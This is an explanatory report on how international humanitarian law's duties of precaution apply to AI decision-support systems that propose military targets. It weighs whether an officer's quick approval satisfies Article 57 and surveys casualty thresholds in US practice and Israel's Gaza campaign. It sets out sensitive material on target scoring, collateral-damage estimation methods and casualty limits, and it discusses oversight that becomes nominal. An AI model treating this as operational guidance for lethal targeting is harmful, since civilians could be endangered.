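# Human judgement and precaution in AI-assisted military targeting

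## What the law of precaution asks and what targeting software does

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take precautions to spare civilians. The rules on precautions took their present form in 1977 in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some armed forces now use AI systems that sort intelligence and propose what or whom to strike. A person must approve each proposal before an attack goes ahead, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop.

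In a hypothetical case, an officer in an operations room has a proposed target on the screen: a house on a map, a man's name, a score for how likely he is to belong to an armed group, and an estimate that six other people are inside. The officer never heard the man's phone calls or watched the house, and cannot trace how the software got from months of records to the score. More proposals are waiting, and pressing "approve" takes a second. Does approving the target this way count as a precaution under the law?

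### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the precautions in attack, the steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. It opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The opening sentence does not specify who holds this duty, which applies throughout an operation, including well before anyone picks a target. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, states that the care required generally rises with the risk to civilians.

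The specific duties come next, and most of them fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

**Verification.** The people who plan and decide on an attack must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective and doesn't have special protection, as a hospital does. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. In the invented case the target is a man, so the officer needs to know that the man in the house is the man in the file, and that he is either a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part.

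**Choice of means and methods.** The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon and the tactic to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They might use a smaller bomb, or strike a man on the road after he has left his family. Under a related paragraph, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. An officer who sees proposals one at a time cannot make that comparison.

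**Proportionality.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must refrain from it if it may be expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no numerical limit on civilian harm and no ratio of harm to military advantage. Six civilian deaths weigh differently against killing a senior commander than against killing a courier, so whether the harm is excessive depends on who the target is as well as on who else is at home.

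Under Article 57, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not specify whose duty this is. The CCDCOE entry places duties on those who carry out attacks as well as those who plan and decide on them, including the pilot or drone crew, who are often the last people able to see the target. Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

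These duties fall on people, not on the software, and usually on several people: the analyst who builds the file, the officer who approves it, and the commander who set the terms. Commanders have always relied on the work of their staff, and the plural in "those who plan or decide" allows for that.

### What is feasible, and what to do in doubt

Article 57 does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated an interpretation that many states share, that a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Relevant circumstances include the weather, the danger to one's own troops and the chance that the target will escape. "Feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to take precautions in choosing the means of attack. It does not qualify the rule on proportionality, so an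 attacker who expects a strike to do excessive harm may not justify it by arguing that a better one was impracticable.

Quéguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, considers these rules clear standards of conduct, even though their wording is flexible enough to allow for inevitable misjudgements. Lawyers therefore judge a targeting decision by the standard of the reasonable commander, which is what a competent commander acting in good faith would have decided on the information available. An honest mistake made with care is not a violation merely because it kills civilians.

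Software that produces targets quickly makes this standard harder to apply. A single reviewer who receives two hundred proposals in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and a longer check may well be impracticable. But the armed force decided how many proposals to generate and how many reviewers to employ. If the queue is treated as one of the circumstances, almost any short check will pass as all that was feasible, whereas treating it as the force's choice means the force has to justify the queue too. The text does not settle the matter, though the duty of constant care favours treating the queue as a choice, because that duty covers the whole operation and not only the last minutes before a strike.

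Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is being used for military action must presume that it is not. Lawyers tend to call both rules the presumption of civilian status. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that this label overstates the rules. For persons, the drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to keep the rule intelligible to soldiers. For objects, the presumption concerns only their use, so it does not protect a building that qualifies as a target because of its location. Both rules apply only when mixed indications create actual doubt. Britain narrows the presumption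 further by applying it only where the doubt is "substantial", while under Norway's manual an attacker weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of holding fire.

On this reading, doubt requires mixed indications, so a display that shows only the phone contacts that incriminate a man, and none that point to an ordinary life, gives the officer no grounds for doubt. A score of eighty out of a hundred does show doubt, and the Protocol sets no score at which a person stops counting as a civilian.

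### States outside the treaty

Nasu and Watts count 177 states that had ratified the Protocol by 2023. The United States had not, in part because its military thought the presumption about objects was impractical for a soldier under fire. Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists Israel among the states that never signed. This matters because much of the public evidence about targeting software concerns American and Israeli systems.

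Customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, fills most of the gap. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) is part of a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect victims of war. It concluded that the duties to take constant care and feasible precautions bind everyone under customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. It traced the idea to a 1907 convention on naval bombardment and found that no state had entered a reservation to the opening paragraph of Article 57. The ILA American Branch (2015), a body of international lawyers in the United States, likewise describes the Protocol's core targeting rules as widely applied by all states. The United States has objected to the method of the ICRC's study and declined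 to accept its conclusions as a whole.

The American position on these duties is closer to the treaty than that quarrel suggests. The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023. Its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, announced in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the new text recognised a legal duty to presume people and objects protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. She said it also had a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets, and that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment. Nasu and Watts object that the new wording is broader than the Protocol's because it no longer depends on doubt,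 and they regard the presumption's customary status as unsettled. American and Israeli officers using targeting software are therefore bound to take feasible precautions, but it is less certain how much doubt should stop them from attacking.

### What the software does

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise a person, who makes the decision. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) describes tools that combine satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals to produce analyses, recommendations and predictions. Four of their functions matter for targeting.

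The simplest thing targeting software does is merge data. It matches records from different sources to one place, vehicle or person, so that a phone number, a camera image of a face and an address end up in the same file. It can also flag objects, using an image-recognition model trained on labelled pictures to mark shapes in new footage that resemble, say, a rocket launcher. To score people, a model learns which traits known fighters share and rates everyone else by how closely they match. Some of these traits are proxy features, such as frequent changes of phone, which raise a person's score but do not make them a lawful target. Lastly, the software can estimate the harm a strike would cause by combining the weapon's effects with a guess at how many people are in the building. The ICRC notes that some states already computerise this estimate, and that commanders use it as one source among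 several.

In a 2024 essay, Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, explain that a machine learning system can select and rank the features it relies on without a person choosing them. Unlike an analyst working from a checklist, the user of such a system often cannot name the feature that decided the result. The ICRC considers that with complex models it may be impossible to understand why a given input led to a given output.

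Armed forces divide the targeting process differently, but software can be used at nearly every stage, and its use at each stage bears on a different legal duty.

| Stage | What the software supplies | Duty it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Merged files, flagged objects, scored people | Verification; treatment of doubt |
| Setting priorities | A ranked list | Choosing the target that endangers civilians least |
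| Planning the strike | A suggested weapon, aim point or time | Choice of means and methods |
| Estimating harm | A predicted number of civilian casualties | Proportionality |
| Approval | The summary on the reviewer's screen | All of the above |
| Strike | Updated imagery and alerts | Cancelling or suspending |

Software may have shaped the identification, the ranking and the casualty estimate before a proposal reaches the officer, and an early error can carry through to the end.

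The ICRC is wary of AI decision-support systems but accepts that careful use can make analysis quicker and more comprehensive, and so improve compliance with the law. A tool can gather online information about where civilians are, or help planners find the weapon that would do the least incidental damage. It could also track civilians' movements and warn troops of their presence, or recognise the emblems that mark a hospital. Zhou and Greipl find that armed forces have so far largely neglected tools built specifically to protect civilians. They also warn that if a force's targeting policy is unlawful, a decision-support system will only apply it faster and more widely.

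Autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The boundary is less firm than this definition suggests. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what the term means. Developers are also blurring the boundary. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues report in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that, since the arrival of large language models, some developers have advertised decision-support systems that act on battlefield data as well as analyse it.

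The distinction matters because the ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, while it has issued preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems. Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in requiring a person's approval. When that person lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome, lawyers and engineers call the oversight nominal, and the two kinds of system differ little in practice.

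### The argument, step by step

The worry about the officer at the screen can be stated as a four-step argument, with each step open to different objections and evidence.

1. **Precaution needs judgement in each case.** Whether a check was feasible, whether a doubt remains and whether expected harm is excessive all depend on the facts of one attack. Zhou and Greipl add that such assessments are too complex to turn into formulas or numerical values, and that a human being must make them. Other lawyers answer that Article 57 demands a careful result, whoever or whatever produces it. This is a dispute about the meaning of a legal text, and no experiment will decide it.

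2. **Judgement needs time, information and the power to refuse.** An officer who has seconds to look, sees only a score, or expects a reprimand for every rejection is in no position to judge anything. The best reply is that precaution is the work of a whole chain of people, so a brief final check may be enough if the earlier ones were sound. To test that reply one has to know what happened upstream: who verified the data, how old it was, and where commanders had set the casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. The rules that armed forces used before AI show how much of this they once reserved for senior officers.

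3. **Complex data, scale and speed take these things away.** Here the argument makes a claim about fact, and it could turn out to be false. Software that does the sorting might leave an officer more time for the doubtful cases, provided the force does not spend the saved hours on more strikes. Testimony about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, bears on the time that reviewers had. The record of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI analysis of surveillance data, bears on speed and staffing, and the strike on a school at Minab in Iran on whether anyone checked what the target had become. Research on the personal data behind target lists shows what a reviewer could trace. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, come closest to a direct test, because they can measure the detection rate, the share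 of a system's wrong targets that the human reviewer catches and rejects.

4. **So approval alone does not satisfy the law.** The weight falls on "alone". Even if every earlier step holds, it does not follow that the software is unlawful or that each strike approved in this way was a violation, since someone else in the chain may have verified the target properly. What does follow is that an armed force cannot answer a question about precautions by pointing to the officer who pressed the button. It would have to show what that officer could see, how long the officer had, and how often reviewers said no. Several of the ICRC's recommendations aim at these conditions, among them interfaces that let users challenge an output without burying them in information, and tests of how people behave with the system before anyone uses it in war.

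## Does the law require a person's judgement or only a careful result?

The ICRC and several academics read Article 57 as requiring people to make certain decisions, whatever tools they use. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads it as a set of analyses that a person or machine must carry out properly. Eric Talbot Jensen is a law professor at Brigham Young University and helped write the Tallinn Manuals, two expert restatements of the law on cyber warfare.

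Both sides would condemn an officer who approves the output of an unreliable system without checking it, but they disagree about reliable systems. If software identified targets more accurately than any officer could, the ICRC would still want the officer to think about each attack, and Jensen would ask which legal rule required this.

### The case for a human decision

In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC argued that the rules on attacks call for "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry them out. Any AI they use, including a decision-support system, must leave them able to make these judgements. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Taylor Woodcock take a similar view. Dorsey argues that software can inform an assessment of proportionality but never replace it. Woodcock distinguishes systems that supply information from those that would recommend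 a verdict, such as "this attack is proportionate", and considers the second kind unfit for their purpose.

The plainest support for this view is the treaty's wording, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), calls this phrase one of the few evident signs in IHL that a human being must be present. The drafting history also supports it. In the 1970s the delegates argued about which ranks the duties should bind. Switzerland complained that the phrase could burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and announced that it would read the duties as binding only the high command. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a very large majority preferred a single rule for every situation, including close combat, where even a low-ranking officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. All of them seem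 to have assumed that the decision-maker was a person, but that is weaker than requiring it, and they had no reason to consider software that proposes targets.

According to the same commentary, an attacker should weigh civilian harm against military advantage with common sense and in good faith, and has a fairly broad margin of judgement in doing so. Software, unlike a commander, can't be honest or dishonest about the purpose of an attack. But the commentary is a non-binding aid to reading the treaty, and this passage concerns proportionality, not every precaution. A commander might also show good faith by relying on a system that had passed demanding tests.

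Woodcock's argument depends less on the law's wording. A speed limit is a rule that a camera can apply, whereas proportionality is a standard, and applying it takes discretion in the circumstances. IHL limits harm partly by requiring decisions of a certain quality, so comparing whether people or machines cause fewer violations leaves out part of what the law requires. On Woodcock's account, making such a decision means considering each attack on its own terms, weighing things that have no common unit, and recognising the value of a human life. A machine learning system instead matches the new case to statistical patterns in old ones.

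The technical part of Woodcock's argument is dated, because it relies on a 2018 account of machine learning and language models can now read a description of an unfamiliar situation and reason about its particulars. The point about the value of life doesn't depend on what software can do, because it rests on the idea that only a being who can die can grasp what killing means. That is a serious moral argument but less clearly a legal one, and the ICRC has described the need for human agency in decisions to use force as an ethical demand parallel to the legal one.

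### The case for an analysis that a machine could do

Jensen argues that the rules "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and that machines may one day complete it as well as people do, or better. He writes about autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems, which makes his the hardest case. If Article 57 lets a machine do the whole analysis, it can hardly forbid an officer from relying on one.

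He treats constant care as largely a matter of design, meaning that an army must build and use its autonomous vehicles and cyber tools so that they avoid harming civilians. Verification raises the technical question of whether the system can distinguish a military objective from a civilian object, and he finds no legal ground for deciding in advance that it can't. The duty to choose the least harmful means and methods, he says, applies to every weapon alike and adds nothing special for software. In his view, a state that fields an autonomous weapon must make sure the weapon can apply the rule of proportionality and stop an attack when new evidence arrives from outside or from its own sensors. He concedes that the decision inherently requires judgement only for the choice between several targets of similar military value. Even there, he concludes that the machine must be able to decide correctly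 and that states should test whether it can.

He proposes a standard of the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best that is humanly possible. He draws on Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human decision-makers as a product of its history. Opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke the Martens Clause, a provision first adopted in 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers the case. Kurosaki replies that the clause would support a weapon that spared more civilians.

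Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in 2016 that a person who simply presses a button to fire when a computer indicates, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Jensen answers with an example from Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and can't see it. The pilot hasn't gathered the intelligence or analysed the law, and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Attacks like this are routine. Jensen infers that the duties in Article 57 fall on many people, from the commanders who send a system into battle to those who research, produce and approve it, and that there is no need to fear a gap in accountability.

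The example does not fully support his argument. The pilot did not need to judge the target because a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed it before takeoff. An officer who approves a software proposal is in the same position only if someone had already done equivalent work on that particular target. If the software itself merged the records and produced the score, there may be no such person. Such a broad reading of who plans or decides on an attack also fits the treaty's wording poorly, since an engineer who trained an image classifier three years ago has influenced the attack without planning it or deciding on it in any ordinary sense.

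Jensen also relies on the disagreement among states. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, argued in 2019 that the treaties do not seek to enhance human control for its own sake, and that control is a useful means of protecting civilians. Britain looked for control across a weapon's whole life and doubted that direct human involvement in every detailed action was always practical or desirable. Greece and Germany thought that the law already required some human control over selecting and engaging targets. This disagreement is good evidence that states have accepted no separate rule of human control. It is weaker evidence against the ICRC, which claims to be interpreting duties that states accepted in 1977, because disagreement over a treaty's meaning does not by itself make the more permissive reading correct.

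His conclusion also holds only if states put each system through a rigorous weapons review, the legal check they are supposed to make before fielding a new weapon, and repeat it as the system learns. He admits that states do not always do this. A force might never review its decision-support software, on the ground that advice is not a weapon. It could not then rely on his argument, since nobody would have shown that the software did the analysis well.

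He does not judge by results alone either. An officer who approves an unchecked file has not done "everything feasible to verify" the target, even if the strike happens to kill the right man, because that duty concerns what people do beforehand.

### Questions of fact and questions of evaluation

Nearly every duty in Article 57 combines questions of fact with questions about how much is enough, but both sides tend to write as if the article called for only one kind of thinking.

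| Duty | Questions of fact | Questions of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is the building a school? Is this the man in the file? | Is another day of watching feasible? |
| Treatment of doubt | How often is a score this high wrong? | How much doubt should stop the attack? |
| Means and methods | How far will each bomb throw fragments? | Is a safer tactic worth the added risk to the crew? |
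| Proportionality | How many people are inside? | Would their deaths be excessive? |
| Choice of target | Which site has fewer civilians nearby? | Do the sites offer a similar advantage? |

Most of what lawyers have written about subjectivity concerns proportionality, where the decision-maker must compare civilian deaths with military gains that have no common unit. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the factual half of verification, where Jensen's reading is strongest. Testers can show a system ten thousand buildings whose use they already know, count its mistakes, and test officers the same way. If the software makes fewer mistakes under realistic conditions, an officer's common sense is no reason to prefer the officer.

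The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, explains why the same test is hard to build for proportionality. An algorithm learns from precisely labelled examples. Anyone can label a school, but the law's terms are deliberately vague, so precise labels for them can hardly exist.

Verification requires more than recognising things correctly. Someone also has to assess how far a house contributes to the fighting and what destroying it would gain. Assessing people is even harder. Under the ICRC's guidance, which is controversial, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if, among other things, the act has a "belligerent nexus", meaning that it serves one side against the other. Vestner (2024) points out in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that this depends heavily on what the person seems to intend, which is difficult to establish.

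Doing "everything feasible" includes deciding when to stop looking. Suppose a system identifies a man with 90 per cent confidence, and a drone could settle the question by watching for six more hours, during which he may leave. Whether to wait depends on what he might do if he escapes, what else the drone is needed for, and the one in ten chance that a strike on the wrong man would endanger the people in the house. Better software can improve these estimates, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

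### The reasonable commander

Ian Henderson and Kate Reece, in a 2018 article on the reasonable commander, describe the standard for proportionality assessments as "objective but qualified", although lawyers often call the assessment subjective. The qualification is that a court must take the position of someone with a commander's training and experience and the information reasonably available at the time, without using hindsight. The court then applies an objective test by asking what a competent commander in that position would have concluded, whatever the actual commander believed. An officer who sincerely thinks that killing one courier justifies forty civilian deaths can therefore still break the law.

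"Subjective" here means that somebody has to weigh things without a formula for comparing them. Their answer is still open to criticism, and the 1987 commentary itself rules out a purely subjective evaluation. But the standard allows a range of decisions, so two careful commanders can decide differently and both act lawfully.

Kurosaki thinks the law does not require a person to do the weighing. He argues that the standard grew up around military commanders, but that lawyers could adapt it to machines. Part of the treaty's wording supports his view, because an attack is unlawful if it "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and the text does not specify who must expect it. But the same provision requires those who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from deciding on any such attack. It is hard to see how an officer could refrain because of a harm that the officer never considered.

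The phrase "reasonably available" is also hard to apply when the officer sees only a software summary of the evidence. If the system holds records suggesting that the man is a baker, but the summary omits them, the armed force has information that the officer lacks. If a court considered only what was on the screen, a force could protect its officers by showing them less. The better view is that a reasonable commander asks what the summary omits, or makes sure beforehand that it includes such records.

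### Turning the standard into numbers

Tobias Vestner, who directs research at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and is a reserve legal adviser in the Swiss Armed Forces Staff, expects AI to change the legal standard. Software needs parameters, so a force that wants help with legal assessments must first turn the law's vague terms into quantities. Officers who work with the software will then start to think in those quantities, and allies will share them. Vestner predicts that, in time, a standard of statistical certainty will probably replace the judgement of a reasonable commander acting in good faith.

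He suggests, for example, that a force could define the absence of doubt as 80 per cent certainty that a target is lawful, with an absolute minimum of 50 per cent. It could treat a precaution as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm fell below 20 per cent and it clashed sharply with military needs. He also cites a computer model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and to military gains, such as captured ground and lowered enemy morale, and compares the two.

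Lawyers can inspect written numbers, compare them across cases and object to them, which is difficult with an officer's intuition. But Vestner's account is mostly a forecast of what software will lead states to do, and the official texts do not yet reflect it. The Pentagon's lawyers wrote in their July 2023 manual that excessive harm does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis.

If the scores are accurate and a force attacks a thousand people who each score 80, about 200 of them will be wrong targets. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. With a threshold, the staff who choose the number make this decision instead of the officer at the screen, and they make it once, before they know anything about the people concerned. Vestner would let the threshold vary with the target and the likely damage, which helps, but someone still has to decide how many wrong targets to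 accept at each threshold.

His rule for feasibility has a similar gap. A precaution with a 10 per cent chance of saving a hundred people saves ten on average, while one with a 90 per cent chance of saving one person saves fewer than one. Where both clash with military needs, a 20 per cent cut-off rejects the first, even though it would save more people on average.

Maathuis (2026) built a simulation of proportionality that runs 54 combinations of civilian harm and military advantage through rules drawn from experts. One version counts only physical harm, and the other also counts psychological injury. Comparing them can show how much that choice affects the results, but which version the law requires depends on what "injury" means in the treaty.

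Greipl doubts the appeal of objectivity. On Greipl's account, lawyers in this field tend to imagine an ideal decision-maker free of emotion and bias, and companies describe their software in much the same terms. That ideal makes software look better than any officer, but developers build their own assumptions into the software. A tool that screens for threats by gait may flag a disabled civilian whose way of walking was absent from its training data, and an officer who shares the developers' assumptions won't notice the mistake. This objection to treating a score as neutral also applies to the officer's own judgement.

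### How far experts agree

The consistency of human judgement matters if a machine has to match that judgement or a human has to correct the machine. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reported an experiment on this with 1,483 participants: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) is the journal version.

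Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base, and was told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted the site as a legitimate target were then asked how many civilian deaths they would accept. They could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians died, name the highest number of deaths they would accept, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers varied the order of the two scenarios and whether the attack was in the past or the future. They also had some participants first judge an attack that would kill 30 civilians, to test whether an arbitrary number shifted their answers towards it.

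The academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle implies. But they disagreed on how many deaths to accept. Those who named a number gave the following answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
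|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The ranges leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, including some enormous ones. For the headquarters, the officers' median was 50 deaths and their mean was 11,448. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers, and neither did academic discipline among the scholars, but the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. The researchers gathered these answers well before the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so the answers are not evidence of what officers did there.

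Between 89 and 97 per cent of academics and officers accepted the sites as legitimate targets, compared with 70 to 74 per cent of the public. The scenarios specified what each site was, so the experiment shows that experts apply the category of military objective in much the same way once the facts are settled. It doesn't show that people are more reliable at verification than at proportionality, because verification in a real operation consists mostly of establishing those facts.

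Real commanders might also differ less than these participants did. They know how much a given headquarters matters to the war and can consult intelligence staff and a legal adviser, whereas each participant had to imagine the military value from a written scenario. But the middle half of the officers' answers ranged from 30 to 200, which is too wide a spread to be explained by a lack of detail in the scenarios alone, especially as Statman and colleagues had told everyone that the attack was necessary.

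If trained officers disagree this much, the protection civilians get from a human decision depends heavily on who makes it, which is a problem for the ICRC's side. The disagreement is as much a problem for those who hope that machines will do better. To show that software assesses proportionality as well as a commander, a tester needs correct answers to compare it with, and the experts cannot supply them. A developer who trained a model on officers' answers would have to choose whose to use, because the American and Israeli officers' answers differ. Testers can still compare software with correct answers on questions of fact.

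The philosophical follow-up *In Bello Proportionality* concludes that disagreement on this scale casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting. Amichai Cohen, a law professor quoted by the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on procedure, meaning what the force did before it decided to attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. By that standard, an officer who approves a strike after a few seconds at the screen would struggle to justify the decision, even if the expected deaths fall within the range that many colleagues would accept, unless someone else in the chain can show how they weighed those deaths.

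## Casualty thresholds before AI and in Gaza

Long before AI, some armed forces used casualty thresholds, formally called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, to limit how many civilian deaths an officer could risk without asking someone more senior. American commanders adopted such limits after 2001, and Israel raised its own on the first day of the war in Gaza. As with software scores, the worry is that a number meant to inform an officer's judgement will replace it.

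### How planners predict civilian deaths

A commander who suspects that civilians will be at the site of an attack must estimate the harm to them. NATO forces call this collateral damage estimation, according to Lawfare. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for the whole US military, sets out a five-level method.

Tables list the radius within which each weapon endangers people or buildings, allowing for delivery error. An analyst draws that radius around the target. If no civilian building lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and tries again with tighter conditions on the attack, such as a guided bomb or a fuse that detonates it underground. At the first three levels, the risk is acceptable if fragments would have a less than 10 per cent chance of seriously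 wounding someone standing in the open in a summer uniform.

Analysts predict the number of casualties only at the fifth level, using tables of how many people each type of building usually holds and a factor for the weapon. If the prediction exceeds the threshold, the strike goes to a separate review for sensitive targets. By then the analyst has looked for a less harmful way to attack, so the method includes some precautions.

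The estimate also leaves a lot out, so a strike can meet a casualty threshold and still kill far more people than the threshold allows. Analysts do not count people walking past or cars on the road unless they can predict them. They assume that the weapon will work, and they ignore secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn officers not to mistake the results for "ground truth". In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were in the building, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused the strike if he had known.

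No one knew how large the errors in casualty estimates usually were. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily in 2021 that his team had used old census figures. He said that the Pentagon had stopped investigating strikes on the ground in 2015 and never compared predicted deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to measure how much a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who had worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm differed.

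### American thresholds from 2001 to 2018

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the thresholds to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001 an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, outside his house in Kandahar. Charles Wald, the general in charge of the air operation, wanted to fire, but a lawyer at headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten, who headed the drone cell, was sure they were bodyguards, but Omar drove away.

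Some months later, Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region, held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten says this was partly to end such arguments. If the limit was six and four people were present, a commander could go ahead without arguing with the lawyers. Gersten disliked the result because he thought commanders should make these decisions themselves.

The casualty limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. In the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, it was zero for most targets until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The limit also varied with the target's importance. Gersten gives a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Senior officials had therefore done part of the weighing in advance by deciding roughly how much each kind of target was worth.

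Gersten later helped run that campaign, and sometimes needed to exceed the limit. He told Defense Daily that he had woken General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 deaths, and that Austin always told him to do what he thought best. When there was time, the discussion took hours. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that asking a superior for approval did not always bring a second judgement.

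The Pentagon removed the thresholds from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, complained that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law and gave Islamic State time to commit more atrocities. People who worked to protect civilians were divided. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought that having a number at least made people discuss how much harm was acceptable, and Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars said that lower limits coincided with fewer civilian deaths. Garlasco saw little use in a limit when nobody could trust the estimates. Limits of some kind seem to have survived. According to a War on the Rocks article on the war in Gaza, American strikes go ahead only if the predicted harm stays below an authorised level.

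### The limits Israel used in Gaza

Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing up to 1,200 people. Hours later, at 1 p.m., Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The *New York Times* revealed the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing dozens of military records.

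| Period | Limit on expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often zero, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | 20 |
| From 5 November 2023 | 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| By late January 2024 | 10 for nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

Officers needed special permission to exceed these limits. The October order also applied to the lowest-ranking fighters, whom officers could now strike at home among their relatives. Including these fighters matters as much as the number of casualties allowed, because the American limit for low-level targets had typically been zero.

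A limit on each strike does not limit the total number of civilians endangered. On 8 October the leadership added a daily cap of 500 endangered civilians, which allowed 25 strikes at the per-strike limit of 20, but removed it two days later. Senior generals and sometimes politicians also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. One killed Ibrahim Biari, a senior commander, and by Airwars' estimate at least 125 other people.

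Officers often had only a rough idea of who was in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and wifi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. In an example from Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a house of ten people in a half-empty neighbourhood would count as holding five.

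An estimate like this can be wrong for every house in a neighbourhood even when the neighbourhood total is correct. Suppose a hundred people live in ten houses, half of them flee, and the rest gather in one of the houses for safety. The estimate would be five people per house, but one house would hold 50 and the other nine would be empty.

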